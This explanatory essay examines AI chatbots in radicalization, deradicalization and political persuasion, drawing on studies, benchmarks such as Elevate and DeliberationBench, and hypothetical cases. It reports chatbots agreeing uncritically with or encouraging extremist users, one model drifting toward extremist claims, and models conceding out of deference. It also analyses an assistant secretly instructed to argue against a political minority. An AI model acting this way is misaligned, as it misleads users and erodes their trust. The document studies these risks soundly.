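Excluding Arya, the chatbots clearly challenged or redirected the user in about 55 percent of their replies, agreed with him uncritically in about 20 percent, and encouraged him to go further in 25 of roughly 1,620. Arya encouraged him to go further in about three-quarters of its replies. No chatbot encouraged violence, and even Arya argued strongly against it.

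The mainstream chatbots agreed uncritically with the curious user in 25 percent of replies and with the convinced extremist in 14 percent. This is worrying because someone who is only curious may be the easiest to talk out of an extremist idea. Some replies about women referred men to misogynist communities and influencers such as Andrew Tate.

Risk also rose during the conversations, from an average of 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi sometimes rejected an extremist claim at the start but adopted it by the end. The debunking experiments lasted only three exchanges, too few to reveal such a drift. However, the analysts had set up all the companions to be loyal, edgy and non-judgemental, so those settings may explain part of the difference between companions and other chatbots.

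Changing the subject did not help much either. When an analyst wrote that Jews who stayed silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes, Replika replied, "OMG thank you for getting me these jeans!"

The study measured what chatbots write to researchers playing a role, so it can't show whether any real user became more extreme. Some of its categories are also debatable. "Political action", which covers encouraging lawful protest, is listed as a type of harm in 68 of the 216 replies with the highest risk scores. If a chatbot agrees that Jews control the media and then urges the user to back a fringe candidate, the harm lies in the conspiracy theory, since the user is entitled to vote for anyone. A company that trained its chatbot to avoid every type of harm in the study could steer dissenters away from lawful politics.

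Dukić and colleagues propose that companies set written criteria for spotting conversations that are getting worse, with advice from experts in mental health and prevention. Companies would refer users who pose no imminent danger to sources of help, and would report someone to the authorities only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. This narrow threshold makes sense given how many false alarms a broader one would produce. Argument would be introduced through independently evaluated trials in which chatbots help practitioners calm people down or sort cases, with humans in charge.

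### Elevate

Companies that follow this advice will still need to decide what a good reply looks like. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square developed a benchmark for this, Elevate, which tests how companies' chatbots behave. It does not itself detect, refer or argue with anyone.

According to Windeler and Rice, who work for the two organisations, the test begins with messages that a vulnerable person might send. A panel of researchers and practitioners, some of whom work directly with people leaving extremism, checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, and human and AI judges score it. The makers use the human experts' scores to check the AI judges.

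In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Rice after the team had tested 11 chatbots. In some conversations the user seeks information, and the chatbot should notice a risk and decline to answer fully. In others the user vents a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making the user's views more extreme. A chatbot that refused to discuss any grievance would meet that baseline, but it would leave the user with nobody to talk to, which is Taylor's objection.

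Rice says that people disagreed about where harm begins, both when the team designed the criteria and when the judges applied them, so a chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges fail it. With five expert judges, a reply that two found acceptable could count as a failure in the same way as one that all five rejected. Publishing how the judges voted would let companies see which failures are clear and which depend on a political judgement about how much anger is normal.

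### A chatbot for former militants

Aldous, a chatbot from the company Mythos Labs, comes closer to counselling in custody. In 2025, local rehabilitation programs in Indonesia and the Philippines offered it through WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger to 52 former members of the Islamic State group and two Southeast Asian militant groups. Champion, who interviewed people at the company, reports that it tries to address what drew them into militancy and steer them away from violence. It combines this persuasion with a form of detection, producing risk assessments and psychological profiles for the programs' staff.

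By the company's own figures, 61 percent of users had a lower risk level after three months and none had a higher one. Users knew administrators would see everything they wrote, and 80 percent still chose to talk to the chatbot. One user, who had fought for the Islamic State group, described chatting with it while he rested "as if he were my friend."

These figures are weak evidence that Aldous works. If the risk levels came from its own assessments, users could lower them by writing what the administrators wanted to read. The 80 percent may also include people who feared that refusing would look bad. Reoffending rates couldn't show whether Aldous works either, because it had so few users. Champion cites a study of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States, of whom only 20 offended again, none of them through terrorism. At that rate, only one or two of 52 people would reoffend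 even without using a chatbot.

### What practitioners fear

In 2025 Blasiak and other researchers held workshops and interviews with people who work in deradicalization, youth work and violence prevention. The participants all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships and not replace them. They feared that covert or pushy chatbots would seem like manipulation or surveillance, and they wanted to know who would run the systems and what would happen to the things people disclosed.

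They also warned that one misunderstanding, or the discovery that a supposed person was a chatbot, could permanently put someone off seeking help. Ballot and colleagues found that a chatbot was more persuasive when people thought it was human, but deceiving clients in this way is risky. The deception in a survey experiment ends with the study, whereas a client who discovers he was deceived may stop trusting his human counsellor too.

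Practitioners also lack a shared procedure for a chatbot to follow. They told the researchers that organisations and regions differ in how they first approach people, assess them and decide when a case has become serious. In parts of western Germany, practitioners deal with loose far-right networks that operate largely online, while in the east they more often face established local groups. A programmer who asked when a chatbot should hand Emil over to a counsellor would get different answers from different offices.

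Chatbots have shown some promise in mental health care, but Blasiak calls their possible benefits in countering extremism "largely empirically untested". He would restrict them to low-risk people at an early stage, whereas Aldous is already talking to convicted militants.

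## Which features an AI counterpart would share

Aldous, the chatbot for former militants, could run on the same model as a debunking site that people visit out of curiosity. Whether each is more like an exit program or counselling in prison depends mostly on what the deployer arranges around the model. The AI entries in this table therefore describe what the technology allows, and a particular deployer could change several of them.

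| Feature | Exit programs | Counselling in custody | Coercive re-education | AI belief correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The member | Usually the state | The state | The user, a company or the state |
| Cost of refusing | Loss of the help | Often a later release | Longer detention, sometimes violence | None, unless someone adds a penalty |
| Freedom to leave | At any time | Limited by a sentence or order | Only with officials' approval | At any time, unless someone makes it compulsory |
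| Target | Membership and usually ideology | Beliefs that justify violence, sometimes a wider doctrine | Political loyalty, religion and customs | Any belief the deployer chooses |
| Means | Practical help and discussion | Discussion, practical help and incentives | Lessons, confessions and threats | Argument alone |
| Access to other voices | Open | Restricted in prison | Almost none | Open, though other sources may rely on the same models |
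| Records kept | Case notes | Reports that may affect release | Scores and files that decide release | Possibly every word |
| Who can challenge it | Clients, courts and the press | Courts and inspectors in some countries | Nobody independent | Outsiders, if they can find out what it tells people |
| Scale | Dozens of new cases a year | Dozens to thousands of people | Possibly more than a million people | Potentially every user at once |

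AI differs from all three precedents in its means, its records, its exposure to challenge and its scale.

The older programs back up their arguments with housing, early release or detention. A chatbot has only words unless someone else supplies the rest. Words alone can sometimes change what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which is much easier than leaving an armed group. Those who had talked with an AI model gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation made a detectable difference.

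A chat system can keep the whole conversation, where a counsellor might write a page of notes after an hour's talk, and software can search millions of these conversations. Users in a debunking dialogue state a belief and rate how strongly they believe it, whereas police in Xinjiang had to guess people's opinions from prayer, travel and whether they left home by the back door. A government that obtained the transcripts would have a list of dissenters ranked by conviction, even if the conversations had changed nobody's mind.

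Outsiders may also struggle to see what an AI system is doing. When British police listed a climate movement in a guide to extremism, a newspaper could report it because there was one guide. *Believe Me*, an essay on news and AI, points out that everyone can see how a news organisation has covered a subject, but an AI system may give each person a different story. A reporter could not tell from one conversation whether an assistant was arguing against a whole group.

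Testing can reveal such patterns. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 7,500 conversations with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. On contested political topics, Claude refused to engage with most users but engaged more with conservatives, without accommodating their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. An audit like this shows how assistants treat different users, but not whether anyone ordered that treatment.

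### Four uses of the same model

The five earlier tests of a program cover its target, the person's consent, its methods, whether anyone can challenge it, and whether the person can leave with his beliefs unchanged. The same model can pass or fail them depending on how someone uses it.

Jonas, the former neo-Nazi, visits a debunking site and types that a secret elite runs the banks. He came by choice, chose which belief to discuss, and can close the page. This is closest to an exit program, but it lacks the practical help and the former member who knows what Jonas stands to lose. As it stands, the site meets the standards for target, consent and leaving. It also meets the standard for methods if it states its aim and gets its facts right. It may fail the standard for challenge, since a private site might have nobody to complain to, but that matters less when Jonas can leave. If a teacher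 sets the site as homework and reads the transcripts, the pupils are no longer volunteers and have a reason to write what the teacher wants.

**An assistant that argues unasked.** Suppose a tenth of a country's people want its northern province to become independent. The company that makes the most popular assistant instructs it to argue against independence whenever a user seems to support the idea. Nuria, who supports independence, asks the assistant to correct the spelling in a letter about bilingual road signs. It corrects the letter and adds three paragraphs on what independence would do to pensions.

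Nobody will punish Nuria for ignoring them, and she can leave with her beliefs unchanged. But the company has singled out people for their political opinions, as coercive re-education does, and none of those people asked for the argument. Of the three precedents, coercive re-education is the closest in its target and in who starts the process, though the company confines nobody. The company's approach fails on target and consent, and it also fails on methods and challenge if the company keeps the instruction secret, because Nuria will take an advocate for a neutral helper and nobody will know there is anything to complain about.

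There is some evidence that AI could change people's beliefs. In *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, Petrova (2025) describes a study in which politically biased chatbots swayed both Democrats and Republicans within a few exchanges. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's unstated positions can influence its users' decisions at scale.

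**The same assistant, limited to true statements.** The company now adds a rule that everything the assistant tells Nuria must be true. In experiments, such a rule weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories. It does less here, because no fact-checker can settle whether a province should secede. Suppose there are 20 true points in favour of independence and 20 against. The assistant can give Nuria 15 of the points against and none in favour, and every sentence will be accurate.

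This assistant resembles a prison cleric who argues honestly for the government's side, except that Nuria isn't in prison and never agreed to hear the arguments. The new rule improves the assistant's methods, but the assistant still fails on target and consent, and it manipulates her if it hides whose side it is on. She would gain more if it told her that its operator opposes independence and let her switch the arguments off. It would then be more like a government leaflet, which she can throw away.

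Marco, who is in prison for assault, has to complete ten conversations with an AI model before his parole hearing. Before and after each one, he rates his agreement with the statement "violence is sometimes justified" from 0 to 100, and the parole board sees his ratings. This is counselling in custody, and it most resembles the Saudi course with its exam.

Marco will soon realize that he should give a rating of 80 at the start and 20 at the end. A prisoner who honestly gives 20 both times will show no progress and may look worse than Marco. The scheme fails on consent if refusing means losing a release date Marco was owed. It also fails the test of whether he can leave unchanged, because the board rewards agreement, so even a fair argument comes with a threat. The prison could fix this by requiring only attendance and withholding the ratings and transcripts from the board, though there would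 still be no evidence that the conversations made Marco less dangerous.

### Can there be re-education without confinement?

People who compare AI with the older programs disagree about the case of Nuria's assistant. Some think re-education is a misleading comparison for anything that involves no confinement or punishment, and that using the word for both makes the camps in Xinjiang sound milder than they were. Detainees there did not know when they would go home, and many described torture. Nuria got three paragraphs she didn't want, and she can skip them, use another assistant or call a cousin in the independence party.

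The experiments give this view some support. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies of British policy questions, conversations with AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 points at first, but only 1.9 points of that remained five to ten months later. The participants were also paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which few people would spend on an argument they hadn't requested. People can also learn to be wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that people read before talking with a model that tried to change their views. Detainees, by contrast, have to attend their lessons even if they learn that the teacher is biased.

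The opposing view is that confinement punished detainees but also controlled what they heard and whom they talked to. As Locke's critics noted, a censor can change beliefs without threatening anyone. Similarly, if people rely on one assistant to summarise the news, help with homework and write to the council, whoever instructs it controls much of what they hear.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. In their experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may not be reliably truthful. This influence is also harder to notice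 than confinement. Detainees knew that someone was trying to change them, and some kept their opinions to themselves until they got out, but Nuria may not know that anyone is trying to change her. The assistant also has no reason ever to stop.

Both views are partly right, because imprisonment cut people off from other opinions and also made them suffer for refusing. Controlling an AI assistant can help cut people off from other opinions, but it doesn't make them suffer for refusing. Most of the Westerners who seemed to convert in Chinese prisons did not keep their new beliefs after returning home, which suggests that lasting change depends heavily on keeping other opinions out. An assistant that people consult at home for years could therefore change more minds than a prison did, if it were close to being their only source of information.

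Nuria has a family, a party and a newspaper, so "re-education" is a misleading name for what is happening to her now. The name would become more accurate if her newspaper, her party's website and the rival assistants all came to depend on the same operator.

### A persuader that can't be persuaded

Even a committed believer like Dieter could in principle change a counsellor's mind. In an essay in The Asset, Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse argue that a chatbot, by contrast, takes "essentially zero risk" in trying to convince someone and probably can't be convinced in return. They distinguish a change of belief from momentary agreement, such as when a user gets the chatbot to concede a point.

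In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics. Some debated with a chatbot and others only read a statement. The people's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's stance shifted considerably towards theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the user, and both were most likely to shift after the person told a story from their own life.

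A chatbot that changes its answer when challenged isn't necessarily responding to the argument. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), GPT-4.1 adopted a counterargument 36.2 percent of the time when a user put it forward as a rebuttal, but 26.5 percent of the time when the model judged the competing answers as a neutral evaluator. The difference suggests that the model sometimes conceded out of deference to the user.

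Developers could persuade people by making an AI appear open-minded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants joined a conversation about eating habits in which one AI agent tried to persuade another. After a friendly warm-up, participants changed their own attitudes more if the second agent gave in than if it held out. An operator could script the second agent to give in every time.

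Human persuaders in the older programs weren't always open to persuasion either. Judge al-Hitar promised to change sides if he lost a debate, but he was unlikely to do it. Still, a counsellor who hears the same complaint from 20 clients may decide it is justified and tell his superiors or resign. An AI assistant, by contrast, may apologise to a user who shows that its pension figures are out of date, then give the same figures to another user a minute later.

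*MillStone* (2025), a benchmark covering nine leading models, measures how much outside arguments shift their stances on controversial issues. A model that scored well could still follow an instruction to argue only one side. Nuria's objection would have a lasting effect only if the operator collected the points its model couldn't answer and gave them to someone who could change the instruction.

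### Who supplies the arguments

The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, sets aside liars and propagandists and considers a better case, in which companies use AI to give people genuine reasons for conclusions the companies themselves accept. McKenna still sees a danger:

1. Nobody can think of all the good arguments on an issue alone, so people depend on others to supply them.
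2. People think well about an issue only if the supply, which McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", fairly represents the different sides.
3. AI can produce arguments in enormous numbers, without the time and labour that people need.
4. Only a few companies have the resources to build and run such systems.
5. So a few companies could determine which arguments most people hear.

This doesn't require AI to be unusually persuasive, though in text conversations it can be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models in such conversations shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. McKenna had earlier doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people, because humans are good at watching for signs that someone is untrustworthy.

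The models won by making more claims, which fits McKenna's emphasis on quantity over quality. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. An operator with a weak case could therefore be persuasive by making many points.

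The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run models such as Llama or DeepSeek. The audit of political answers also found large differences between companies' assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues write that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. The independence party could use AI to make its own case to voters.

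But the party might have to rent its AI from the company that opposes independence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a contest have equal access to the best systems, the suppliers gain power by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. Having more suppliers may not add many arguments, either. *Can LLMs deliberate?* found far fewer perspectives in discussions among AI models than in discussions among people (6.5 against 18.8). If that holds for the assistants people use, Nuria could consult several and still miss an argument that one well-informed neighbour would have given her.

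### Reaching all dissenters at once

An AI system could talk with every supporter of independence every week, without the beds, guards and teachers that the camps in Xinjiang needed.

If each round of conversations changed the minds of 10 percent of the remaining dissenters, a group of 1,000 would shrink to 900 after the first round and 810 after the second. After ten rounds, about 349 dissenters would remain (1,000 × 0.9¹⁰), or 35 percent of the original group, although no single round would have looked dramatic.

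This campaign nearly eliminates the minority if people stay persuaded, but many may not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of AI's effect on political attitudes remained after a month. If the rounds were a month apart and 60 percent of the people persuaded went back to their old view between them, the number of dissenters would settle at about 840 of the 1,000, and further rounds would only keep it there.

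No study has yet shown which is closer to the truth, but the kind of experiment described in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) could. The researchers had 770 Italian adults talk with the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, and asked after each session how much their opinions had changed. They have released the data but have not reported whether the effects accumulated.

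Other studies of repeated contact had mixed results. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI became less persuasive as people answered more questions, perhaps because they got used to its style. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's agreement with the AI rose from just over 20 percent to 28.5 percent over a month, but their independent thinking did not measurably improve. Neither study tested repeated arguments against one deeply held conviction. People still unpersuaded after several rounds would probably also be the hardest to persuade, so a constant rate of 10 percent is likely too high.

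Even a smaller effect would matter if the operator were wrong. A single system can make the same mistake with everyone, whereas a hundred counsellors will make different mistakes and some of their clients will notice. Each person the system persuades is one fewer to point the mistake out. Locke had a similar worry about rulers who impose one religion, but with an AI system every conversation could be polite and free of threats. The operator might then take growing agreement among its users as evidence that it had been right.

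### Comparing AI with a deliberative poll

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose the deliberative poll as a standard for judging whether an AI system influences people for the better. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this kind of poll in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens state their views on some proposals, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt argue that AI's influence on a person should resemble that of such a poll.

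The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models, none of which had been told to persuade anyone. About three-quarters of the participants discussed a group of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

If people in the original poll became more favourable to nuclear power and less favourable to a wealth tax, a model does well on the benchmark when its users shift in the same directions. Users generally did shift in the same directions as the people polled, and the relationship was statistically significant both for the questions about American policy and for those about chatbots. The people who had talked about travel showed no such pattern.

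However, the AI conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on the policy questions about the same, whereas the polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a fellow citizen with opposing views is less likely to do.

All six models influenced people in much the same way. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this encouraging, but McKenna's argument implies that it may be a problem. If the models all influence people in the wrong direction, a user can't avoid it by switching to another company's assistant.

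The benchmark measures which way people's opinions move, but not how the model changes them. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They want developers to use other tests alongside the benchmark and not to train models to score well on it.

It also offers little guidance on how anyone should treat a minority. If a deliberative poll moved the average citizen against independence, an assistant that talked Nuria out of her views would be pushing in the approved direction, even though a minority may have good reasons to disagree when both sides are well informed. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that a deliberative poll estimates what a better-informed public would think about options that someone else has chosen. Nuria might prefer more tax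 powers for her province, but the poll would not count that preference if the organisers had left out the option. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI-assisted representations of the public's will to guide political decisions but not to bind them.

The benchmark also omits immigration, one of the main subjects on which exit counsellors argue with neo-Nazis. Hewitt and colleagues left it out because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. All the participants were American, and each had a single conversation lasting about ten minutes.

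It also doesn't account for whether a person could refuse. Marco's parole conversations could score very well if they covered the same proposals as a deliberative poll and moved prisoners' answers in the same directions, even if every prisoner had chosen his answers to please the board.
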